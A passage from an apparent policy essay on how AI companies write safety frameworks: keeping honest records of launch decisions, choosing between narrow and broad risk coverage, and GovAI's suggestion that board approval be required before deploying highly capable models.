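Managers can still record a respectable reason instead of their real one. The company can make this harder by completing the record before the launch, keeping every later edit, and letting people who disagree write their own entry. But staff may write less candidly if they expect prosecutors to read the record, a realistic worry after fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve material on its safety procedures. Shorter and more factual entries would help, though some candour would probably still be lost.

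### How broad should a framework be?

Even with these remedies, a company faces a difficult choice about how much its framework should cover. If it limits the framework to a few measurable dangers, staff know when the rules apply and outsiders can recognise a breach. But there may then be nobody responsible for a danger such as stalking, which is serious for the victims but far below any threshold for mass deaths.

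If a company promises to address "any serious risk", the promise nominally covers every danger, but managers can decide case by case what counts as serious and what response is enough. Critics will struggle to prove that the company broke its promise. Anthropic's policy has some of this problem, since its broad definition of catastrophic risk left the company to decide whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability was covered.

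A framework can ease the trade-off by making the trigger for a review precise and leaving the subject of the review open. GovAI's researchers suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Compliance would be easy to check, and the board could consider hacking, manipulation or a danger that the policy's writers had not foreseen. The board would still need good information from people willing to bring it bad news, and the rule would not cover a less capable model with a serious fault.

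Most companies would probably do better with a narrow framework and a named person responsible for the harms it leaves out. Another policy can deal with a harm such as stalking, but clear limits on the most dangerous models are much harder to replace once a company has made them vague. This arrangement works only if the person responsible can delay a launch. If the company won't give anyone that power, a broader framework may be better, because staff who object to a launch could at least point to a written promise.
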